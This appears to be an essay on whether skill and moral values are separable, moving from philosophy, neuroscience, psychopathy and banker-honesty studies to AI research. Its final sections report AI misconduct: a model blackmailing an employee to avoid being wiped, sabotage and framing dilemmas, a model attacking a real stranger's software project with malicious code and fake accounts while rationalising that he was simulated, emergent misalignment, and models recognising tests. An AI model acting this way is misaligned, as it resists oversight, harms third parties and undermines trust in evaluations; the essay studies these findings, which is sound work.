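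Nadia's rule is a utility function. It gives every act a number, and she chooses the act with the highest one. Grietzer grants that expected utility theory can describe such agents, but thinks the utility function will look unnatural. Unlike an ordinary maximiser's function, Nadia's depends heavily on what she does herself, and not only on how the world turns out. Decision theory allows this, so the claim that rational people have no goals is too strong. Nadia has the goal of acting kindly. But Grietzer is still right that she can't specify this goal and then look for just any means to it, because the means have to be kind too.

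It may also be hard to say which acts belong to a practice. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office, or buys amphetamines. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool, search for papers, or take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Grietzer thinks practices probably have natural boundaries that exclude the takeover, but admits the matter is complicated, since someone has to build offices for mathematicians and that isn't mathematics.

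Grietzer calls such work a support practice, with its own standards. A good marriage therapist, for example, helps a couple without becoming part of the marriage. But an AI therapist on Mars might harm everyone on Earth to get more computing power for its two clients. To prevent this, Grietzer relies on virtues that apply everywhere, such as kindness and honesty. Whether this works depends largely on whose interests the therapist considers. One commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* asks whose interests kindness takes into account, and another says that people who agree on the names of virtues disagree enormously about how to apply them.

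Another doubt is whether a virtue can move an agent. Calling someone a loyal friend may only describe what she does, not what makes her do it. A programmer could write separate instructions for each situation he expects a loyal friend to meet, but the program would fail in any he hadn't foreseen. A maximiser doesn't have this problem, because it can use everything it learns to predict which act will bring about the most of whatever it maximises. Grietzer's rule gives intelligence a similar use, since Nadia can search for acts that score well. But scoring an act requires judging how kind it is in circumstances nobody has described, which is close to what Aristotle wanted practical wisdom for. Without practical wisdom, a clever agent might find acts that score highly but aren't kind.

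A reader of Grietzer's essay raises a problem specific to machines. If the nature of a machine is to optimise, then following the formula means optimising optimisation optimally, which is empty. If a machine has some other kind of excellence, nobody has yet said what it is or why it would resemble human virtue. The reader suspects that Grietzer is imposing a human standard on machines from outside, which Grietzer says people should not do to a practice.

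### Acting for the sake of a value

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan challenges the division by questioning whether people's actions are really means, whereas Grietzer questions whether people have separate ends. Sylvan reserves "instrumental" for reasoning that leads someone to use a means to bring about a result. In his view, when a child builds a toy house, laying a block is part of building the house rather than a means to building it. He considers buying the blocks a precondition, which puts the child in a position to build, rather than a means.

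Other actions don't aim to bring anything about. If you knock before entering your daughter's room, the knock is itself an act of respect for her privacy, not a means of producing that respect.

Sylvan also objects to treating one's own actions as mere means. A man who eats each bite of a sandwich only to finish it gets no pleasure from eating it, while a man who eats each bite as part of eating a good sandwich enjoys them all. At the extreme, a person who regarded the movements of his own hands as tools would be like a puppeteer controlling his own body. Sylvan thinks such alienation is incompatible with full rationality, so no requirement of reason could demand it.

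He proposes that people act for the sake of values, such as equality, truth or happiness. Someone who values liberty and equality may intend to treat others as democratic equals for the sake of those values. She then works out which smaller acts are parts or preconditions of doing so. Each act shares in the meaning of the value it serves, even if it is tedious in itself.

This disagreement is partly about words, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's broader usage counts parts and preconditions as means. The shopper who intends to buy groceries but won't get on her bicycle has a problem whether or not we call the ride a means. Sylvan agrees that practical reasoning needs this kind of order. He also has to leave room for causal knowledge, because a father who takes a dull job for his children's sake need not feel alienated from his work, but has to know that it pays enough to feed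 them. Following Kolnai, Sylvan can say that finding this out is theoretical reasoning. An instrumentalist could accept that and still ask what makes one value worth acting for.

Sylvan's proposal doesn't answer this. He suspects that being a certain kind of creature commits one to certain kinds of values, but he doubts that morality follows from the structure of practical reasoning alone. A man who lives for his family's honour may kill for it, and every step of his plan can share in the meaning that honour has for him.

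Sylvan's proposal does not need a causal condition like Grietzer's. A woman can tell the truth for the sake of honesty in a town where honest people get nowhere and nobody will follow her example. Her act has the meaning Sylvan wants, even though it does nothing to make her or anyone else more honest in future. But because the proposal does not require her act to have that effect, it doesn't ensure that she will still care about honesty after ten years there.

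## Do people who keep skill apart from moral judgement hold together?

A woman who wants to stay honest in a dishonest town might divide her life, telling the truth to her family and lying to her customers. Plato and Korsgaard would expect this division to make her both less good and less able to act. We can't settle whether they are right by argument alone, because that depends on how knowledge, feeling and habit work together in actual people.

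### Intelligent people who choose badly

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain, keep average intelligence and memory but make poor decisions in daily life, according to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*. These patients are relevant to the claim that beliefs and desires are distinct, and to the Humean view that beliefs alone don't motivate action. If knowledge and calculation were enough for pursuing one's ends, these patients should manage their affairs as well as they did before the damage.

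Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues tested such patients with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. The player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, each from any of four decks, without being told how the decks differ. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. The amounts below are for every ten cards in the original design, as described in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

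| Deck | Each card pays | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

A player who took eighty cards from decks A and B would lose the whole stake. Healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B.

The patients might have been unusually attracted to rewards, unmoved by losses, or indifferent to anything in the future. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a review from July 2025, describes how Bechara's group tried to tell these explanations apart. They reversed the game so that losses came at once and gains came later, and the good decks had both the larger losses and the larger gains. Someone who loved rewards or didn't mind losses should have liked those decks. Healthy players learned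 to choose them and the patients did not, which suggests that the patients gave too little weight to the future.

Bechara's group also measured how much the players sweated, a sign of emotional arousal. The patients reacted when they won or lost, but they never developed the reaction that healthy players had before drawing from a bad deck, according to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*. Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily reactions to options, learned from past rewards and losses, steer people away from bad choices, often before they can say what is wrong.

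Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected in 2004 that healthy players don't need such a warning, because they can work out early in the game which decks are better. Bechara's group had asked players open questions about what they knew and felt, which Maia and McClelland thought were too vague to reveal what the players had learned. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes the questionnaire they used instead, in which players rated each deck, gave reasons, and estimated its average result and the number of losses in ten draws. If players who choose well can also explain why, their choices are not evidence that feelings guided them before they knew which decks were better.

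Defenders of Damasio's hypothesis answer that other kinds of evidence support it. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports that they also say the bodily signals need not be unconscious or replace reasoning. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review from May 2025, criticises the hypothesis more harshly. It treats the hypothesis as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory that emotions are feelings of bodily change, and finds the evidence against an important role for the body "rather overwhelming".

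These criticisms are about why healthy people choose well. They don't dispute that the patients chose badly, though the patients may have done so for a more ordinary reason than indifference to the future. The first eight cards of deck B all pay $100 without a loss, so anyone slow to give up a first impression would keep choosing that deck.

Some of the patients Bechara and colleagues described in 1997 could say which decks were bad but drew from them anyway. They resemble the shopper who knows she must get on her bicycle but stays in her chair. A Humean can say that the patients' knowledge didn't affect their choices because no feeling about future losses connected the two. An opponent of Hume can say that the damage impaired their ability to see what was worth choosing. The results of the card game fit both descriptions. The game also has no moral content. The patients failed to win money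 for themselves, which doesn't support the idea that a skilled planner must care about other people.

### Are people with little moral concern bad at getting what they want?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines a lack of empathy and remorse with manipulativeness and impulsive behaviour. Psychologists usually treat it as a matter of degree. It allows a small test of the orthogonality thesis in humans, because if skill depended on moral concern, people with strong psychopathic traits should be poor at pursuing their own ends.

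Psychopathic people's lack of concern doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding morality. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2021), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled results from 4,376 people. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers on tests of moral decision-making and 0.10 on tests of moral reasoning. Even at the larger figure, psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers. Most psychopathic people apparently know what others count as wrong.

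*Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart, Schmidt and Mier, 2024) combined 50 studies of 5,694 adults to examine the abilities people use to carry out plans, such as stopping an impulse, thinking several steps ahead, switching between tasks and holding information in mind. Overall, the more psychopathic group performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the other group, so its average member would still do better than about 41% of the other group. The deficit in planning was larger, at 0.50 standard deviations, but small studies with striking results had probably inflated both figures.

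The total hides differences between traits. Some questionnaires measure boldness, disinhibition (acting on impulse) and meanness (coldness towards others) separately:

| Trait | All abilities | Planning | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.27 |
| Disinhibition | −0.29 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| Meanness | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

Meanness, the trait closest to a lack of moral concern, was almost unrelated to the deficits. They were associated with disinhibition, as expected, since disinhibition scores partly measure poor impulse control.

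The pattern was less clear in studies that used an interview-based checklist, the standard method in prisons. In those studies, the difference was −0.18 for cold and manipulative traits and −0.23 for an impulsive, antisocial way of life. But in a newer and larger study that used the same checklist with 811 prisoners, those with more of the cold and manipulative traits did better on tests of these abilities (Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues, 2025, *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*).

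Burghart and colleagues left out tasks with rewards and punishments, which are closer to ordinary prudence. Results on such tasks are mixed among convicted offenders. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Decision-Making in Offender Populations* (Jones, Hewson and colleagues, 2019) reports three earlier studies in which psychopathic people chose less advantageously and three that found no difference. It also pools ten studies that used the Iowa Gambling Task and finds no significant difference between 426 offenders with mental disorders and 415 controls. Many of those offenders had disorders other than psychopathy, so this is only indirect evidence.

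Two studies of individual offender groups suggest that antisocial behaviour matters more than coldness. In *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found no general link between psychopathy and performance in the card game. In a dice game, only the antisocial part of psychopathy was linked to risky choices. In *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, men with antisocial personality disorder made worse bets than non-offenders, whether or not they were also psychopathic. They took longer to bet as the odds worsened, so they seem to have noticed the danger but not adjusted their bets, rather like Bechara's patients.

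Studies of prisoners are likely to miss people who are immoral but prudent, because prisoners are the ones who got caught. Prison life may also impair people's thinking. Burghart and colleagues found no significant difference between their 30 articles on offenders and their 20 on people in the community. However, the type of sample was confounded with how psychopathy had been measured, so Burghart and colleagues couldn't examine the two separately.

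Outside prison, people with high levels of psychopathy differ most clearly in what they care about. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* describes volunteers who scored above the 95th percentile for psychopathy. The value they placed on another person's welfare fell more steeply than usual as that person became more socially distant. This is a difference in ends, and it doesn't show how well these volunteers pursue their ends.

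Evidence from workplaces is less favourable to them. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* reports a meta-analysis of 166 samples and 49,350 people, in which those with stronger psychopathic traits tended to do their jobs less well and to help less beyond their duties. But job performance measures how well someone serves the employer's ends. An employee who does less work for the same salary may be serving his own ends well, as long as nobody notices.

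*Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* found that Greek prisoners with higher psychopathy scores cooperated less and returned fewer favours in games played for real rewards. Refusing to cooperate can earn a player more in a single game, but it may not benefit him over a lifetime if people learn to avoid him. Like Gauthier's straightforward maximiser, a cold person may prosper as long as he keeps meeting new people who can't tell that he is unlikely to cooperate.

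Coldness towards others and skill in planning therefore seem to be largely independent. This gives the orthogonality thesis some support, though only over a narrow range of ends. People with psychopathic traits mostly want familiar things such as money, status and excitement, and none of them is nearly as intelligent as the agents Bostrom had in mind.

### The man who ran the trains

The studies of psychopathy don't test compartmentalisation, because a man who is cold to everyone isn't divided. MacIntyre begins his lecture on compartmentalisation with a man he calls J, who scheduled trains for a railway. Early in his career J was curious about what the trains carried, but his superiors told him it was none of his business. He learned not to ask, and he still didn't ask when the trains were carrying munitions and taking Jews to extermination camps. When questioned afterwards, he said sincerely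 that he hadn't known, and that it wasn't for someone in his position to know.

MacIntyre accepts that some roles rightly require people to ignore some facts. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if the candidate is insufferably arrogant and the prize will make him worse. But a clerk in a lost property office shouldn't return a handgun to an owner he knows to be dangerously paranoid, whatever the office's rules are. To tell these cases apart, a person needs a standard that doesn't come from the role.

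MacIntyre thinks people can't acquire such a standard alone. They make mistakes about particular cases, and can trust their own judgement only if friends, relatives or colleagues have tested it by criticism. So they need places where people question the standards of their roles and where their answers affect what they do. A compartmentalised society has few such places.

MacIntyre illustrates the result with power-company executives who, at work, couldn't take seriously the idea of reducing total electricity use. As consumers and citizens they could, and they seemed unaware of the change. MacIntyre says that if one of them had raised the idea in a policy meeting, his colleagues would have treated it as a joke, and if he had persisted, as "background noise". People often meet one set of acquaintances at work and another at home, so there may be nobody able to notice the inconsistency.

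This is thin evidence, because MacIntyre was a minor participant in the study, calls the discovery incidental, and gives no figures. An executive could also defend his two answers by arguing that citizens should decide how much electricity the country uses and that his job is to supply it, just as the examiner leaves character to others. But he would have to consider both roles together to make that defence, and MacIntyre's point is that the executives didn't appear to do so.

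MacIntyre holds divided people responsible for what they do, even though they have lost the standpoint from which they could have judged it. Even a ticket-seller has to decide whether to be cheerful or sullen, careful or careless, and these decisions naturally raise the question of whether to play the role in this way at all. Someone who always stops thinking just before that question has trained himself to do so. Others may encourage him, but he has to cooperate, which is why MacIntyre calls the divided self a co-author of its own divisions.

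These claims are in some tension, because it is hard to see how people who can't judge their roles could be refusing to. MacIntyre's position is easier to accept if people lose the ability gradually. On that reading, J could have asked about the freight as a young man but had made himself almost unable to ask by the time it mattered most.

### Bankers tossing coins

An experiment can test part of this by changing which role people have in mind. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) reports one with 128 employees of a large international bank. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group about their jobs and the rest about unrelated matters, such as how much television they watched. Each person then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but the employees were paid only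 if their winnings at least matched those of someone picked at random from an earlier trial.

Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses. The employees who had answered questions about television reported 51.6% wins, which is compatible with complete honesty. Those who had answered questions about the bank reported 58.2%, so they must have reported about 16% of their losing tosses as wins.

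Reminders of work had no significant effect on 133 people in other industries, and questions about banking had no significant effect on 222 students. This is evidence against the idea that thinking about work or money makes people in general cheat. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of banking weakens people's honesty. Bankers reminded of their jobs were also more likely to agree that social status depends mainly on financial success.

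Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region, 148 bankers in the Middle East and 514 people in other jobs. Reminding the bankers of their work made no significant difference to the number of wins they reported. Among the Asia Pacific bankers who didn't know of this kind of research, those reminded of their jobs reported an average of 5.3 wins in ten tosses and the others 5.2.

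The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. The new one offered smaller rewards. In the Middle East, the reminder may not have worked, because it didn't lead bankers to complete more word puzzles with banking terms. But the puzzles may have been at fault, since many people turned "_ _ oker" into "cooker", a local word for a stove, instead of "broker". The choice of banks may matter most. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Ritter's *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019) reports that Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were less likely to volunteer. The bank in their own study had been involved in several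 prominent legal disputes.

The evidence for a split between the banker and the private person therefore comes from one bank and a fairly small sample. Even there, the split was incomplete. Tossing coins for a survey isn't part of banking, so if the bank's standards caused the cheating, a few questions were enough to make people apply those standards outside their work.

In Rahwan's Asia Pacific sample, both groups of bankers reported more wins than a fair coin would be likely to produce, so some people were cheating whether or not they had just been thinking about work. If the results of both studies are right, these bankers were less divided than the ones Cohn studied, but that did not make them more honest.

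### Which of them is unstable?

Bechara's patients are unstable in that they want to win and keep making choices that lose, and they have the same trouble in daily life. But they haven't set their consciences aside. A cold, self-controlled person has little conscience to set aside, and nothing in the studies of psychopathy suggests that coldness alone makes someone's plans fail.

People divided by role are harder to classify. Suppose one of MacIntyre's executives spends his days lobbying for a new power station and his evenings helping a campaign to use less electricity. He is dynamically inconsistent, because each evening he undoes some of the day's work. Whether he is reflectively stable depends on where he is. If someone offered him a drug that would make him care about reducing consumption all the time, he would refuse it at work but might accept it at home.

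Separating skill from moral judgement could also make J worse at his job. He had to avoid learning what his trains carried, and a scheduler who doesn't know which trains hold munitions may leave one standing beside a crowded platform. Moral and technical judgement often need the same facts, so a person who shuts out facts to protect himself from moral judgement may make worse technical decisions.

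None of this means that the division will soon break down. Cohn's bankers had spent an average of 11.5 years in the industry, and without a reminder of work they still reported their coin tosses more or less honestly. If the effect of the reminder was real, they had worked by lower standards for years without adopting them in the rest of their lives. But bankers who found the division unbearable may have left the industry, and the experiment didn't follow anyone over time.

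MacIntyre expects divided people to be stable. He says that nothing in the divided self tends to bring it into conflict with the established order, because it meets each setting's requirements and never compares them. In his account, people with integrity are the ones who live under tension. The executive who raises his worries about electricity in the policy meeting keeps to one set of standards, but he may well lose his influence there. If he left those worries at home, he could go on for years, as long as his work and home lives stayed separate.

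## Does training an AI system's skills leave its values alone?

Researchers can retrain a large language model in one skill and then check what has happened to the rest of its behavior, a test nobody can run on a banker's character. Developers first adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts human writing well. They then fine-tune it by adjusting the weights further on a much smaller set of examples that show how it should behave in a particular kind of task.

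A language model's skills are the tasks it can complete. We can loosely call its tendencies to help, harm or deceive people its values, though it is debatable whether it wants anything. In the experiments below, researchers changed one part of a model's behaviour and looked for changes elsewhere.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o model on examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes. The original model rarely wrote such code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time.

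Betley's group then asked both models selected questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, according to Nature Asia, and the original never did. The fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity when asked for philosophical reflections. Betley's group named the effect "emergent misalignment" and also found it in other models, including one from Alibaba.

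*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Fine-tuning on insecure code taught models to produce it whether or not the users in the examples had requested it, but only the model trained on unrequested insecure code became harmful on other subjects, so the skill did not bring the bad values with it. The habit of giving people dangerous code they hadn't asked for seems to be what spread.

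The exact rates are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured misalignment changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with different judges or cut-offs. The usual scoring also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so it might count a damaged model's disturbing nonsense as misalignment. Damage probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though, since training on the similar code in the teaching control should have done similar damage.

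### Why harm spreads

A model could learn to give users insecure code in at least two ways, by becoming harmful only when it writes code or by becoming harmful in general. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the "loss", a measure of how badly the model's output matches the training examples, and either change would reduce it.

Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) describes research that compared the general solution with the narrow one. The general solution had a lower loss and held up better when disturbed, and separate training runs produced the same internal representation of it. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training tends to produce the general one.

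In a follow-up study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to steer training towards a better solution. They found no strong run that matched the training examples as well and behaved better on other subjects. They also recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text) for each test question before the narrow fine-tuning, and these predicted how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training prompts and test questions in similar directions. It seems that narrow training changes something the model already uses for many subjects, and that the damage to each subject depends on how the model represented it beforehand.

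Some researchers describe this shared factor as a persona. They subtract a model's activations when it is told to be kind from its activations when it is told to be evil, and find that narrow fine-tuning moves the model along the resulting direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to treating models as if they had human personalities, and looks for the explanation in how training data generalise. The cause is still contested, but the two explanations may be compatible, because people who knowingly do one kind of harm often do others, and a model that learns to predict human writing could pick up that pattern.

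None of this counts against the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible agents. The experiments are evidence about what current training produces. These models learned their associations from human writing, and a system trained on something else might have different ones. Even if no existing method could make a model harmful only in code, such a model would still be possible.

### Training on reasons

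*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that whether good conduct spreads from a narrow task, as bad conduct can, depends on what the training examples contain. The researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested older versions of its model Claude on fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude handles a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe Claude. It can blackmail him or let the wipe go ahead. The other dilemmas offer chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

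The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three dilemmas, after fine-tuning on different examples. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
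| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude acts well in every example of the second kind, but training on these examples achieved little. Examples with the same good actions worked much better when Claude also reasoned about its values. The advice examples worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test, even though in them the user faces the dilemma and Claude only talks about it.

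The difference was greater outside the test. Training on similar dilemmas lowered the misbehaviour rate on the test dilemmas but did not improve results on separate, broader automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour. A developer who trained and tested only on dilemmas would have greatly overestimated how much Claude's values had improved.

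Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour alone. Their evidence is good but doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. Claude produced the advice by drafting each answer, then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. But rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

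Training a Claude model on documents about its constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the training included no conversations about dilemmas. This result fits Grietzer's view that values which apply to everything an agent does are more robust than a distant goal, but it doesn't test that view.

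In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of Anthropic's research priorities, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So the advice examples show what careful training can achieve, but Anthropic does not regularly achieve it.

### Did training for skill cause the blackmail?

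Kutasov's group attributes Claude's blackmail to a gap in its safety training rather than to the training that made it more capable. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which Claude had no tools. When Claude later worked as an agent that could send emails, its good conduct in conversation did not fully carry over, and it reverted to patterns from its original training on human writing, which includes many stories about dangerous AI.

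In support of this explanation, Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, as though its safety training were partly tied to the name. Even after training on the constitution, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. MacIntyre's executives also changed their standards, but in response to a change of role rather than of name.

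The evidence that skill training left the model's values alone is weaker. The group showed that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further training by trial and error, but it chose training tasks meant to make the model harmless. Training that rewarded only success at difficult tasks might have had a different effect. The group says its methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if training encouraged cheating.

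### Calling an attack harmful and making it anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

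In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Starting from each version, they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the attack.

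Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test once the researchers had added about four statements. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 statements. It continued in only three of 25 when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack. The direct prohibition therefore changed its behavior far more than the information about who would suffer.

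A Humean might say the model had the right belief about harm but no desire that made the belief matter. Some of Bechara's patients likewise identified the bad decks and still drew from them. But the model gave its verdict when asked, and may never have reached it while working. Across the models Järviniemi and colleagues studied, 11% to 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In the other runs, the written reasoning didn't mention such harm, much as J never asked what his trains carried.

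When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was himself an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that everything was fake. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

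Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suggest training may have favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning. If they are right, training for skill did change the model's values, or at least its willingness to notice facts relevant to them. They admit their evidence is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. Their suggestion could be true of Mythos 5 even if Kutasov's group is right about the older models.

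Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between judgement and conduct. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. But the gap depended partly on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

The researchers also tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to, but the reasons it gave for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so its record is little evidence of restraint. OpenAI's later and more capable GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 7% of runs.

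The improvement in Anthropic's later models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often. Their training may have closed the gap between judgement and conduct, or made them better at recognising a test.
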